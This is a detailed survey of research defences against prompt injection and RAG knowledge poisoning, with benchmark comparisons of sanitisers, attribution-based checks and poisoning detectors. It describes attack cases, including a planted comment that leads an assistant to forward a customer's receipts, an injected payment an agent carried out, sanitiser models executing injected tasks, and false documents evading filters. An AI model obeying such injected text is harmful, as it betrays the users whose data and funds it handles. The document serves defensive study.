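Geng and colleagues argue that attackers face a dilemma, because an injection that is better at making a model obey also attracts more attention and is easier to find. The software depends on the unusual instruction to the model. When they replaced that instruction with the user's own request, the software removed text needed to fulfil the request, and the question-answering score fell from 59 to 42 out of 100.

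The main tests of PISanitizer used six tasks from LongBench, a benchmark with inputs of 4,000 to 20,000 tokens. Without a defence, most attacks on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded more than half the time. With PISanitizer, none succeeded more than 4% of the time. About 80% of the tokens it removed were part of an injection, and it removed about 90% of the injected tokens. On clean text it removed less than one token on average, and the scores for the users' tasks didn't change. Cleaning a text of several thousand tokens took about 1.8 seconds.

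Rennervate (Zhong et al., December 2025) also uses attention, but from the answering model itself. For each token in the retrieved text, a small trained detector combines the attention from all heads and response tokens into one score. The system averages each score with those of neighbouring tokens and removes the tokens that look injected. It reports an attack only if enough of these tokens occur in a row, so a few isolated errors don't cause a false alarm.

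To support this kind of detector, Zhong and colleagues built a dataset of 100,000 injections with a label for every token, covering 300 tasks and five attack methods. They tested Rennervate on five models and six datasets, and report that it detected and removed injections better than 15 other defences. Rennervate needs access to the answering model's internals, whereas PISanitizer can use one open model to clean text for any other.

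### How the sanitisers do in other researchers' tests

Each system's developers report very low attack success rates, but those results don't always hold for other kinds of text. Geng and colleagues compared four of the sanitisers against a combined attack on the LongBench tasks. The table gives the average attack success rate over the six tasks, in per cent. For clean text, it gives scores out of 100 on two tasks and the average time per task, including the answering model's time.

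| Sanitiser | Attack success | Answering questions, clean text | Finding the right paragraph, clean text | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 59 | 100 | 10 |
| PromptArmor | 56 | 59 | 100 | 11 |
| DataFilter | 21 | 48 | 33 | 16 |
| PromptLocate | 1 | 46 | 27 | 761 |
| PISanitizer | 0 | 59 | 100 | 10 |

PromptArmor used GPT-4o as the checking model here, as it did when it reduced attack success to 0.5% in Shi and colleagues' test. Geng and colleagues had to write their own version of PromptArmor, which could account for some of the difference in results. They suggest the main reason is that the injection is only a tiny part of a long text.

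DataFilter stopped more attacks but damaged clean text. Geng and colleagues note that it was designed for shorter texts and may not generalise to long ones. PromptLocate stopped nearly all attacks, but it removed a lot of clean text and took more than 12 minutes per task because it had to classify so many segments. DataSentinel, the detector it relies on, flagged every clean text in all six tasks. These tests favour PISanitizer, the only one of the four designed for long texts.

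Sanitisers can also struggle with shorter texts. Datta and colleagues tested three of them on the BIPIA benchmark. On the code tasks, attacks succeeded 83.0% of the time without a defence, 78.5% with PromptArmor, 59.5% with PromptLocate and 40.5% with DataFilter. On emails, PromptArmor had no benefit, since attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time with it and 32.5% without a defence. In their speed test, they ran PromptArmor on a model with only eight billion parameters. If they also used such a small model on BIPIA, that would explain part of the poor result.

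Both teams were comparing their own system with rivals. Alimaskina, Shveykin and colleagues had less at stake in *Self-Study Reconsidered* (June 2026), since they were studying something else. Developers often train a model on questions and answers that another model has generated from documents, and they wanted to know what happens when the documents contain instructions. The step in which a model answers a question with a passage in its prompt is much the same as in RAG.

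The test passages came from three collections, and each had a short instruction inserted in the middle. The 17 types of instruction differed in how strictly they were worded, what they required, whether they conflicted with the question, and their layout. Some required only a fixed phrase in the answer or a certain format. Six open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters wrote the questions and answers, and another model judged whether each answer had followed the instruction.

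The table shows average results for three filters, in per cent. The last column is the share of the original passage's characters that remained after filtering.

| Filter | Answers that followed the instruction | Clean text kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7 | – |
| Keywords and patterns | 12.6 | 100.0 |
| ProtectAI's injection classifier | 22.0 | 93.0 |
| PromptArmor | 66.3 | 98.4 |

The simplest filter did best on both measures. It splits the passage into sentences and paragraphs and drops any that contain phrases typical of overrides or policies. Most of the test instructions were explicit rules, which suits such a filter. Alimaskina and colleagues say it works most reliably on straightforward overrides, and that the remaining failures were concentrated in a few types. This filter's result is weak evidence that keywords are enough in general, because the patterns in *The Mirror Design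 Pattern* missed most of a more varied set of attacks.

PromptArmor's result is harder to reconcile with its developers' tests. It did best with the two Gemma models, lowering the rate from over 92% to between 42% and 47%. With Qwen3-32B it lowered the rate only from 92.4% to 80.3%, although Shi and colleagues found that the same model made almost no errors on AgentDojo. The content of the injections may explain the difference. AgentDojo's attacks tell an agent to do something plainly outside the user's task, such as sending data to a stranger, while a rule about the wording of an answer could look like part of the document. PromptArmor is also the only one of the six sanitisers in this comparison, so the comparison doesn't show how the other five would have done.

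The filter was still needed with a more capable answering model. When the user asked for a summary and the inserted text forbade one, Qwen3-1.7B followed the inserted text 26% of the time and Qwen3-32B followed it 95% of the time. Alimaskina and colleagues think the smallest model stayed on task mainly because it couldn't carry out the competing instruction.

### When the sanitiser carries out the injection

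A sanitiser that uses a language model exposes that model to the injection. The simplest rewriting defence asks a general model to paraphrase the retrieved text, in the hope that the injection will stop working. This defence seemed to work well in Datta and colleagues' tests on AlpacaFarm, where the answering model seldom followed the injection and did the user's task well.

Datta and colleagues then examined the paraphrasing model's output and found that the model had carried out the injected task itself in 82.7% of cases. The command was gone by the time the answering model read the text, so an attack success rate calculated from final answers alone counts these cases as successes for the defence. This probably also affects the results on BIPIA, where paraphrasing had the second-lowest attack success rate on emails, at 16.5%, and the highest score for the user's task. Datta and colleagues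 attribute these results to the paraphrasing model absorbing the attack.

Datta and colleagues accept that paraphrasing a document may work well if the paraphrasing model runs in a sandbox without the tools that the injection calls for. But the paraphrase still goes into the prompt, and a sandbox does not ensure that it is faithful to the document.

Other designs give the model less opportunity to act on what it reads. In PromptArmor, by Shi and colleagues, the model only says whether the text contains an injection and copies out the injected span, which ordinary software then deletes. In their tests, 55% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 as an undefended agent, but it missed only 0.1% of injections when asked to look for them. They conclude that a model can be vulnerable to injection and still be good at recognising it. Their evidence comes mostly from standard attacks, and Datta and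 colleagues showed that text optimised against a language-model detector can usually evade it.

DataFilter's model has to write out the whole text, as a paraphrasing model does, but its training rewards copying and penalises any response to the injection. SONAR avoids the risk of such a response by using a model that only scores sentences. PISanitizer uses its model's tendency to follow instructions to find the injection. The model produces only one token at a time, and the software discards that token.

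### When the instruction is what the user needs

PISanitizer looks for text that a model would obey, regardless of who wrote it or why. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that it therefore removes harmless instructions too. On AgentDojo, with no attack, GPT-4o completed 82% of the users' tasks without PISanitizer and 71% with it. Geng and colleagues examined 13 cases in which the sanitiser had affected the result and found that 11 contained a harmless instruction the task depended on. In one, the instruction was to pay an amount by bank transfer to a given account, which the agent needed to know. When there was an attack, PISanitizer reduced attack success from 48% to 3% and raised the share of tasks completed from 40% to 67%.

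The bank transfer is a delegated task, like the customer's request to follow the refund steps. Geng and colleagues say that such an instruction is hard to distinguish from a malicious one without knowing whether the account is legitimate. A better measure of attention wouldn't supply that information.

A filter that deleted every imperative would also delete legitimate content, such as the to-do list for the week in one of AgentDojo's emails. DataFilter partly avoids this by giving its model the user's request and prompting it to remove commands, requests and questions but keep content that supports the user's task. Wang and colleagues report that utility on AgentDojo stayed within one or two percentage points of the undefended agent's. The filter still depends on the model's judgement of what the task needs, and in Geng and colleagues' tests on long texts, that judgement or the copying of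 the retained text often went wrong.

Quotations raise a similar difficulty. Suppose one of the retailer's own staff asks the chatbot what the old attack in the kettle page's comments said. The answer is the injection quoted in the security notice, so if a sanitiser cuts the quotation, the chatbot can't answer. The same sanitiser might be right to cut the quotation when a customer asks about refunds, because the answer doesn't depend on it.

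Manuals and legal texts lose even more, because much of their content is commands. If a sanitiser cuts the clause in a contract that requires a tenant to give two months' notice, a summary of the contract will be wrong and its reader will have no way to notice. The average share of text kept doesn't reveal such losses, because a filter can keep 99% of a contract's characters and still remove the notice clause. Alimaskina and colleagues suspect that the 7% of clean text that ProtectAI's classifier removed was mainly technical text it had mistaken for injections.

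After PISanitizer cleaned the attacked texts, summarisation scores returned to their normal level, but code completion scores reached only 35 to 40, compared with 42 without an attack. Geng and colleagues suspect that the sanitiser removed a few harmless tokens along with the injection and that code is more sensitive to such gaps than prose.

Harmful text can remain even after a sanitiser removes the whole injected instruction. On a benchmark where the attacker adds both an instruction and some data for it to work on, PISanitizer reduced attack success from 75% to zero. But the score for the user's task recovered only to 67, compared with 76 without an attack, because the injected data was still there and interfered. PISanitizer leaves such data in place, so it also does nothing against knowledge poisoning.

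Geng and colleagues suggest using their system to find instructions without necessarily deleting them. A person could then confirm a sensitive step such as a payment, or a security policy could determine whether the agent may take it. Some other systems select which text to remove only after the model proposes an action.

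## Sanitising in light of the action the model proposes

An injected instruction to send an email or make a payment causes harm only if the assistant acts on it. A defence for an assistant with tools therefore need not run until the model proposes a consequential action. It can then check which text led to that action. If the assistant reads a planted command but proposes only what the user wanted, the page may not need cleaning.

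Waiting for the model to propose an action also gives the defence more information. As Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *AgentSentry*, the same action can have two explanations. Sending an email may be the next step in the user's task, or it may result from an instruction in a retrieved document. A defence can test which explanation applies by changing what the model has read and checking whether it still proposes the action.

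### How CausalArmor finds the text behind an action

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), a team from Google and Seoul National University, present a defence of this kind in *CausalArmor*. They separate tools that only read, such as search, from privileged tools that write, send or execute something. CausalArmor does nothing until the agent calls a privileged tool after reading outside text. It then measures how much the user's request and each earlier tool result contributed to the call, by leaving them out one at a time. This is leave-one-out attribution. For a piece of text X, a proposed action Y and the full context C, the influence of X is

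Δ_X = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X)

where P is the probability that a model gives to the action. If the action becomes much less likely without X, the influence is large. A value near zero means that the model would probably have proposed the action anyway.

Longer tool calls tend to produce larger differences, because the probability of a call is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. CausalArmor therefore divides each influence by the number of tokens in Y, so that one threshold can serve for short and long calls. It flags a tool result S if

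Δ_S / |Y| > Δ_U / |Y| − τ

where U is the user's request and τ is a margin set by the operator. With a margin of zero, CausalArmor flags any tool result that has more influence than the request. A higher margin flags more text, and an infinitely high one flags everything.

Companies that sell access to closed models usually don't let customers calculate these probabilities, so CausalArmor uses a small open model, Gemma 3 12B, as a stand-in for the agent's model. It scores the full context and the shortened versions in one batch. In Kim and colleagues' tests, stand-ins of about that size or larger detected nearly all attacks. In their July 2026 conference slides, also titled *Causal Armor*, they say the remaining open question is how well a small model represents the influences in a larger one. They can't check this directly for closed models.

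### A worked example

Suppose the customer asks an assistant with access to their email how long they have to return the kettle. The assistant reads two pages, one containing a planted comment, then proposes to forward the customer's receipts to a stranger. The proposed action is 20 tokens long. The probabilities in the table are invented.

| Text left out | Probability of the action | Influence | Influence per token |
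|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | – | – |
| Customer's request | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.007 |
| Page with the planted comment | 0.01 | 4.38 | 0.219 |
| Other page | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

The request has an influence of log(0.80/0.70), about 0.13, and the page with the comment has log(0.80/0.01), about 4.38. With a margin of zero, CausalArmor flags that page but not the other. Dividing by length doesn't change this result, because it divides every score by 20, but it matters when the operator sets a nonzero margin. With τ at 0.01, the cut-off drops from 0.007 to −0.003, so CausalArmor flags the other page as well.

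If the customer had asked the assistant to forward the receipts and given the address, removing that request would have made the action very unlikely, so CausalArmor would probably not have flagged either page.

### Cleaning the page and masking the reasoning

A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash in the main tests, sanitises each flagged tool result. It is prompted to remove injected commands and keep facts relevant to the user's request. Kim and colleagues say that they also give it the definition of the tool the agent proposes to call, which should help it distinguish the text that led to that call from legitimate information. However, the prompt in their appendix includes the user's request and the name of the tool that returned the text, but nothing about the proposed action.

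Cleaning the text may come too late, because the agent may already have accepted the injection in its written reasoning. In one of Kim and colleagues' cases, a user asked an agent to read a landlord's notice and follow it. The notice announced a rent increase, and an attacker had added a demand for an unrelated payment. The sanitiser removed the demand, but the agent had already reasoned that the payment was necessary, and it relied on that reasoning and paid.

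CausalArmor therefore replaces everything the agent wrote after the first flagged text with a placeholder, and the agent proposes its next action again. In the landlord case, the agent then updated the rent as the user wanted. Masking reduced the average attack success rate from 1.75% to 0.29% and hardly changed utility on harmless tasks. It also removes a record that developers might need when something goes wrong, so Kim and colleagues recommend keeping suitable logs.

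### Sanitising everything or only what is flagged

Kim and colleagues' hardest test was DoomArena, in which a language model plays the attacker. It reads the conversation between a shopper and a retail assistant and changes the product catalogue in response. With Gemini 3 Pro as the assistant and no defence, attacks succeeded 88.87% of the time. CausalArmor reduced this to 3.65%. When there was no attack, CausalArmor lowered utility from 73.57% to 70.96% and made the assistant take 1.38 times as long. The PIGuard classifier was nearly as secure, with attacks succeeding 5.57% of the time, but it cut utility to 55.13%.

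The comparison with sanitising everything comes from Kim and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo, which also included PromptArmor, a defence that checks every tool result. The table shows the percentage of harmless tasks completed and the time taken as a multiple of the time without a defence.

| Agent's model | Tasks, no defence | Tasks, PromptArmor | Tasks, CausalArmor | Time, PromptArmor | Time, CausalArmor |
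|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.6 | 41.2 | 56.3 | 2.44 | 1.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89.4 | 74.2 | 82.5 | 2.20 | 1.27 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.8 | 77.3 | 86.6 | 1.78 | 1.22 |

The two systems were about equally secure, since neither let through more than 0.7% of any of the three types of attack. CausalArmor was faster and interfered less with ordinary tasks, although it still lowered the two stronger models' performance on them by six or seven percentage points.

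Sanitising everything may reduce utility by less than the table shows. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) ran PromptArmor on nearly the same tasks and found a loss of only about three points with Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with twelve in the table. The two teams may have set up PromptArmor differently.

Selective sanitising may also run often on harmless decisions. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, rebuilt CausalArmor from its published description because they had no access to its code. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 3.4% of attacks succeeded against the rebuilt version, while Kim and colleagues had reported at most 0.62%. In a separate sample of 26 harmless decisions, the rebuilt version started sanitising in 18, adding an average of 2.4 seconds each time. Ahad and colleagues caution that their version is not identical to the original, and that unnecessary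 sanitising need not make a task fail.

An operator choosing a margin has to decide which mistake would be worse. In a research note, *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense* (2026), Hermon and colleagues compare a translation service with an agent that moves money. The translation service's operator might prefer to keep a sentence that looks like an instruction, while the agent's operator might prefer to have it ignored, because acting on it could be expensive.

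### What the theoretical bound depends on

Kim and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the probability that an attack succeeds:

P(success) ≤ T · M · e^−(β + γ)

T is the number of steps the agent takes, and M is the number of malicious actions available. The margin β is the smallest amount by which the right action's log-probability exceeds that of any malicious action when the sanitised text is left out. The margin γ is the smallest amount that including the sanitised text adds to this difference. If both margins hold at every step, no malicious action has a probability above e^−(β + γ), and summing this bound over the M actions and T steps gives the limit.

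With 10 steps and 5 malicious actions, the limit is about 1.7% if the margins add up to 8. If they add up to 2, the formula gives 677%. No probability can exceed 100%, so the limit is informative only when the sum is above 3.9.

Kim and colleagues did not measure the margins for every malicious action, so the formula gives no figure for a real agent. As indirect evidence, they note that strong models complete most harmless tasks and that sanitising makes the user's request the main influence again. The second assumption also contains much of the conclusion, because a positive γ means that the sanitiser has already worked.

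The operator's margin τ does not appear in the formula. Raising τ may increase γ, but Kim and colleagues warn that cleaning more text can remove evidence the agent needs, so the results won't necessarily improve.

The CausalArmor paper acknowledges several other limits. Leaving out one piece of text at a time may miss influence spread over several pieces, although on AgentDojo a single piece was usually decisive. The paper suggests that future versions test groups of pieces. The sanitiser can make mistakes, and if it has to clean text at many steps, the overhead approaches that of sanitising everything. Influence measured with the stand-in model may also differ from influence on the agent's own model. The paper recommends CausalArmor only as one layer of defence, alongside limits on tools and user confirmation of risky actions.

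### When a document should have a large influence

CausalArmor's test assumes that the user's request is the main influence on a legitimate action. Ahad and colleagues question this with an example in which a user asks an agent to send money to Alice but doesn't give her account number, so the agent looks it up. The number strongly influences the transfer, but the user still chose who gets the money.

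One test used 24 matched cases in which the action and the user's permission stayed the same, and only the source of one necessary value changed. Moving the value from the request to a legitimate tool result made the action look more like an attack in all 24 cases with both scoring models. With a margin of zero, this changed the decision from "allow" to "flag" in 20 cases with one model and 18 with the other.

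The signal is still informative, since unauthorised actions, such as paying someone other than Alice, scored worse on average than authorised ones. But the harmless change of source shifted the score more, on average, than the loss of authorisation. When Ahad and colleagues set the threshold so that it flagged no authorised actions, it caught only 25% of the unauthorised ones with one model and 37.5% with the other.

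In some tasks, the request can rarely be the main influence. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, give the example of an agent choosing a software package from a catalogue. They argue that because the request names no candidates, the catalogue outweighs it in every decision, honest or not.

Delegated tasks raise the same problem. If the customer asks the assistant to follow the refund steps on the kettle page, the page should determine what the assistant does. CausalArmor cleans a flagged page and lets the agent continue, so the task can still succeed if the sanitiser keeps the legitimate steps. The sanitiser kept the rent increase in the landlord's notice, but that was a statement of fact. Refund steps are instructions, so the result would depend more on how well the sanitiser distinguishes legitimate instructions from injected ones.

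AttriGuard, a system by He and colleagues, is designed to weaken commands in tool results while keeping facts such as account numbers. When an agent proposes a tool call, a model rewrites the tool results as plain third-person statements, and the agent chooses its action again from the rewritten text. If it makes an equivalent call, AttriGuard allows the original one. Otherwise, AttriGuard blocks the call and reminds the agent of the user's task.

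None of the four standard attacks tested on AgentDojo succeeded against AttriGuard, though the agent took about three times as long. AttriGuard uses the rewritten text only for checking, and the agent otherwise works from the original. In a test with GPT-4.1 mini, making the agent work only from rewritten text lowered utility on harmless tasks from 70.6% to 61.8%.

AgentSentry, from Zhang and colleagues, also reruns the decision with cleaned text. If the action seems to depend on the removed instructions, the agent revises it and continues from the cleaned text. Zhang and colleagues report no successful attacks in their main tests and false-positive rates between 2.1% and 5.2%.

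Ahad and colleagues found that AttriGuard also had trouble with matched cases, blocking 47.1% of authorised actions and 36.3% of unauthorised ones, a difference within the margin of error. It did better in full runs with text that conflicted with the user's request, where the unauthorised outcome occurred in 2.9% of runs instead of 24.3%. After AttriGuard blocked an unauthorised action, the agent went on to do what the user wanted in 12 of 13 cases, but after it blocked an authorised action, the agent failed to do so in all nine.

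AgentWatcher, which has a second model read the most influential text, was better at separating authorised from unauthorised actions, but only when the outside text agreed with the user's request. In that case, it flagged 4 of the 24 authorised actions and 21 of the 24 unauthorised ones. When the outside text conflicted with the request, it flagged all 48 actions.

He et al. exclude full delegation from AttriGuard's intended scope. If a user tells an agent to complete the to-do list in a file that strangers can edit, an attacker only has to add an item, and measuring influence can't establish whether that item is genuine. Partial delegation is within scope. In their example, the user asks the agent to email Alice if a web page is in English and Bob if it is not. The page's language may determine which of them gets the email, but text on the page has no authority to add Carol as a recipient.

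### Systems that only answer questions

A chatbot without tools never proposes a privileged action, so CausalArmor would never start its check. He et al. also exclude attacks that only change what a model writes.

Leave-one-out attribution can also be applied to answers. *ContextCite* (2024) describes a method that scores how much each source contributed to an answer and passes the highest-scoring sources to a person, who checks them for injections. Comparing each source with the user's request would make little sense, because the request doesn't contain the answer.

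Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026) address this in *RAGuard*, which is unrelated to the perplexity filter of the same name. They point out that a genuine passage and a poisoned one can both be important to an answer, so they look for signs that a passage is causing confusion. Their filter generates one answer from all the retrieved passages and another without each passage in turn. It then gives each passage the score

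A = (1 − s) + λ · max(0, ΔH)

where s is the similarity between the answers with and without the passage, ΔH is how much the model's uncertainty falls when the passage is gone, and λ is a weight, set to 0.5. The filter drops the passage with the highest score. With five passages, the model has to produce six answers before the final one.

No attack succeeded against this filter in Kumar and colleagues' completed tests on one standard set of questions. The attacks were false passages written by a language model, and the researchers say the filter does not cover injected instructions. Simpler attribution methods have done worse. *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025) reports that two of them, ContextCite and AttriBoT, traced poisoned passages poorly, and attributes this largely to their use of a single measure of contribution.

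## Detecting false content that contains no command

The kettle page gives a false refund period of 14 days instead of 30. This statement contains no command and is relevant to the customer's question, so an instruction detector has nothing to detect. For the same reason, nokast-secureRAG missed nearly all the passages from PoisonedRAG.

In *Trustworthy RAG*, Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026) measured how detection gets worse as planted text becomes more like ordinary text. Their detector combines five signals: override phrases, odd formatting, contradictions within a document, contradictions between documents, and distance from the other retrieved documents. They altered 30% of the documents in a collection built from TruthfulQA, a set of questions with counterintuitive answers. The detector caught every added instruction, 53% of added contradictions and 20% of subtle changes such as false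 qualifiers. It caught none of the documents where they had swapped a name or a number, a change like turning 30 days into 14.

Each figure comes from only about 15 altered documents, and some of the misses may be documents the retriever never fetched, because the scoring counts those as misses too. But the four types ranked in the same order in repeated runs, and Giri and colleagues attribute the failure on swapped values to a limit of surface signals that tuning won't fix.

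### What a check can compare the statement with

To find out that 14 days is wrong, a system needs other information. It can check whether the retrieved documents agree, compare the claim with what the model learned in training, or consider the quality of each source.

The model's own knowledge helps with well-known facts, but operators often use RAG for facts the model doesn't have, such as one shop's refund terms. Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *RAGSentinel* that defences based on the model's knowledge are less useful where that knowledge is limited. The usual test sets can hide this problem. In *ShieldRAG*'s tests, GPT-4o answered 82% of the HotpotQA questions, 90% of Natural Questions and 94% of MS MARCO without any documents. A defence that lets the model rely on its memory will do well on such questions, but the results may not apply to a company's internal files.

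Researchers disagree about whether to judge a document's reliability by signals such as its search rank or date. *ReliabilityRAG* treats search rank as a sign of reliability because search engine developers have spent more than two decades making rankings harder to manipulate. For other collections, it suggests signals such as citation counts for academic papers and last-update dates for company documents. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) doesn't rely on ranks or timestamps because attackers can manipulate both. One of the attacks tested in *ShieldRAG* gives its false document a recent date and apparent endorsements from institutions.

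Most defences therefore depend mainly on agreement among documents, and some add one of the other two sources of information.

### SeCon-RAG: extracting meaning, then filtering twice

*SeCon-RAG* (Si, Zhu and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) uses both agreement between documents and the model's own knowledge. A language model first extracts the entities each document mentions, the relations between them, and the document's aim. For the retailer's help page, the entities might be the retailer, the kettle and the 30-day period. The aim might be to explain refunds, and one relation would link the 30-day period to returns of the kettle.

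The first filter runs before retrieval and has two parts. One part turns every document into a vector, groups similar vectors, and flags documents unusually close to the centre of their group, because an attacker's documents on the same question often have similar wording. The other part treats the extracted entities and relations as a graph. A language model scores this graph from 0 to 1 for its similarity to the graphs of ten documents that the researchers had checked by hand, and a document with a low score is flagged. Si and colleagues expect genuine documents to have densely connected graphs, while a planted claim often has few links to the text around it.

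The filter removes a document only if both parts flag it:

removed = (too close to its group's centre) AND (too unlike the checked documents)

This rule protects genuine documents that merely share a topic, since similar wording alone is not enough to remove them.

The second filter, the conflict check, runs on the retrieved documents just before the model answers. A language model uses the extracted information to check whether each document fits the user's question, agrees with the other retrieved documents, and is compatible with the model's internal knowledge. It then labels the information as poisoned, conflicting, irrelevant or trustworthy, and answers using only what it labelled trustworthy. The first and third checks would not catch the false refund period on the kettle page, so detection would depend on whether the other documents contradict it.

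Si and colleagues tested SeCon-RAG on Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO with five answering models. The table shows PoisonedRAG's attack success rate (%) on HotpotQA at the lightest and heaviest levels of poisoning.

| Answering model | No defence, light | No defence, heavy | SeCon-RAG, light | SeCon-RAG, heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30.5 | 81.8 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46.4 | 89.1 | 5.5 | 8.0 |
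| Mistral 12B | 58.0 | 98.2 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 | 96.4 | 18.4 | 10.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 65.5 | 98.2 | 21.8 | 2.3 |

With SeCon-RAG, GPT-4o answered 83.6% of the questions correctly under heavy poisoning, compared with 11.9% without the defence. On clean documents, SeCon-RAG raised accuracy on HotpotQA by 5 to 14 points, depending on the model.

With four of the five models, SeCon-RAG let through more attacks when there were fewer planted documents. TrustRAG, an earlier defence that also groups similar documents, did the same with all five. This is probably because a few planted documents don't form a noticeable group.

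The conflict check contributes more than the first filter. In an ablation test on HotpotQA with Mistral 12B and heavy poisoning, removing the first filter raised attack success from 8% to 25% and lowered accuracy from 74% to 71%. Removing the conflict check raised attack success to 56% and lowered accuracy to 68%. Those last two figures add up to more than 100%, so some answers must have counted as both correct and successfully attacked.

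SeCon-RAG needs several calls to a language model and someone to check the reference documents by hand. On a heavily poisoned version of Natural Questions, it took 1.06 minutes per batch, compared with 0.67 for TrustRAG. Si and colleagues acknowledge that the system depends on accurate extraction.

### RAGSentinel: poison as an outlier

RAGSentinel, published in August 2026, looks for the document that disagrees with the rest. It measures how each document changes the internal state of an encoder, a separate open model that turns text into numbers, rather than comparing the documents' wording.

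The encoder first reads the question alone and then reads it again with each retrieved document. For document i, the change is

δᵢ = h(question, documentᵢ) − h(question)

where h is the encoder's internal state at the end of the text. The software drops the dimensions that hardly respond and shortens unusually large changes. All the documents are about the same topic, so their changes have a component in common. Subtracting the average change removes this component and leaves a remainder zᵢ, which should reflect what is particular to the document.

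The software then finds the geometric median of the remainders, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. A few extreme values can't move it far. On a line, for example, the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 have an average of 22 but a median of 3. Each document gets the score

dᵢ = (1 − λ) · (distance from the median) + λ · (average distance from the nearest neighbours)

where λ adjusts automatically to whichever distance varies more between the documents. The second distance catches a document that points in roughly the majority's direction but has no close neighbours. RAGSentinel removes documents with high scores and keeps at most half of those retrieved, so the model answers from no more than five documents out of ten.

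The main tests planted one document among ten. With Mistral 7B as the answering model, RAGSentinel cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 40% to 4% on Natural Questions, from 60% to 9% on HotpotQA and from 34% to 5% on MS MARCO. Without an attack, it lowered Mistral 7B's accuracy by no more than five points, but it lowered Llama 3.1 8B's from 76% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 86% to 72% on MS MARCO. Part of this loss may occur because RAGSentinel discards half of the documents even when none are poisoned.

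Replacing RAGSentinel's geometric median with an ordinary average raised attack success more than any other change to the system. RAGSentinel took 0.85 to 1.16 seconds per question, about twice as long as a system without a defence.

Quan and colleagues argue that a false claim leaves a trace in the encoder that rewording can't remove. They also prove that the filter keeps only unpoisoned documents if those documents are the majority and lie close together in the encoder's space, and the poisoned ones lie far enough from them. They don't claim that every false document lies that far away. The method measures distance from the majority, so the proof does not cover cases where the majority is wrong.

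The results got worse as that majority shrank. With two planted documents out of ten, attack success stayed below 14%. With four or more, the model gave the attacker's answer more often than the correct one, and with five, accuracy on Natural Questions was 31%.

### GuardRAG: poison as a cluster

*GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, October 2026) starts from the opposite assumption and looks for documents that agree too closely. It is unrelated to the two filters called RAGuard. In 896 of 900 cases with several planted documents, the planted documents were closer to each other than to the genuine ones. The clustering method put all the planted documents in one group in 862 cases.

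GuardRAG retrieves ten documents instead of five, drops near-duplicates and groups the rest by meaning. The distance at which two documents count as similar depends on the question, because documents on some topics are more alike than on others. To set this distance, GuardRAG sorts the documents' distances to their nearest neighbours and takes the midpoint of the largest gap. An upper limit on the distance prevents overly loose groups.

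Each group with at least three documents gets a suspicion score:

S = r · log(n + 1) · 1/(σ + ε)

Here r is the similarity between the question and the group's centre, n is the number of documents, σ is their average distance from the centre, and ε is a small constant that avoids division by zero. A large, tight group that closely matches the question therefore scores highest. GuardRAG removes the highest-scoring group, unless every group has fewer than three documents.

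With GPT-4o and five planted documents, GuardRAG reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate from 30% to 8% on HotpotQA, from 40% to 0% on Natural Questions and from 23% to 2% on MS MARCO. With Llama 2 13B, it reduced the rates from 77–87% to 2–8%.

An ablation test on HotpotQA with three planted documents tested the two steps separately and together. Retrieving ten documents instead of five reduced attack success only from 76% to 74%. Clustering the original five reduced it to 8%, but the model answered only 60% of the questions correctly. With both steps, attack success was 3% and accuracy was 86%, because the additional documents replace evidence that clustering removes.

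Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that agreement among legitimate documents can look like coordination. When they added reworded versions of correct passages to clean retrieval results, GuardRAG removed 35.6% of the legitimate documents, and accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. Exact copies did not cause this problem, because the system drops near-duplicates before it looks for groups. On the kettle question, several help pages that explain the 30-day refund in slightly different words could look like a coordinated attack.

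RAGSentinel and GuardRAG can both work in their own tests because those tests use different numbers of planted documents. One false document among nine honest ones is an outlier, while five that support the same false answer form a group. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that a small number of planted documents may leave too weak a pattern for GuardRAG, and RAGSentinel fails as planted documents approach half of the total. An operator doesn't know in advance how many documents an attacker has planted for a particular question, so it isn't safe to rely on either method alone. SeCon-RAG covers both cases to some extent, because its first filter looks for tight groups and its conflict check looks for disagreement.

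### ShieldRAG: several candidate answers and a second search

Planted documents don't always form one group. *ShieldRAG*, published in November 2026, tests "mixed poisoning", in which three attack methods supply documents for the same false answer. The methods produce text in different styles, so a clustering filter has no shared style to detect.

ShieldRAG doesn't try to identify all the poison in the first search. It uses the first documents to find out which answers are possible, and then searches for evidence about each one. It works in three stages:

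1. A filter removes documents that share too few or too many words with the question. The model then writes a candidate answer from each remaining document separately. On the kettle question, the candidates would be 30 days and 14 days.
2. The model rewrites the question once for each candidate, and the retriever searches again. It excludes the documents that produced the candidates, so they can't serve as evidence for themselves.
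3. The model condenses the new documents into a note, leaving out conflicting and unsupported claims. It separately writes down what it already knows about the question, and answers from the two texts together.

The candidate answers guide the second search, but the model doesn't receive them when it generates the final answer. When the researchers included them, accuracy fell and attack success rose on all three sets of questions.

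With Llama 3.1 8B and five planted documents per question, ShieldRAG answered 57% of questions correctly on HotpotQA, 77% on Natural Questions and 80% on MS MARCO. Attacks succeeded 14%, 5% and 10% of the time, compared with 88%, 64% and 66% without a defence. With TrustRAG, the best of the other defences in this test, attacks succeeded 21%, 13% and 14% of the time.

The next table shows the results, in percentages, when the researchers removed one part at a time and tested on Natural Questions, again with five planted documents.

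| Version of ShieldRAG | Correct answers | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 77.0 | 5.0 |
| Without the consistency filter | 70.0 | 12.0 |
| One candidate answer instead of several | 60.0 | 22.0 |
| First documents allowed in the second search | 64.0 | 19.0 |
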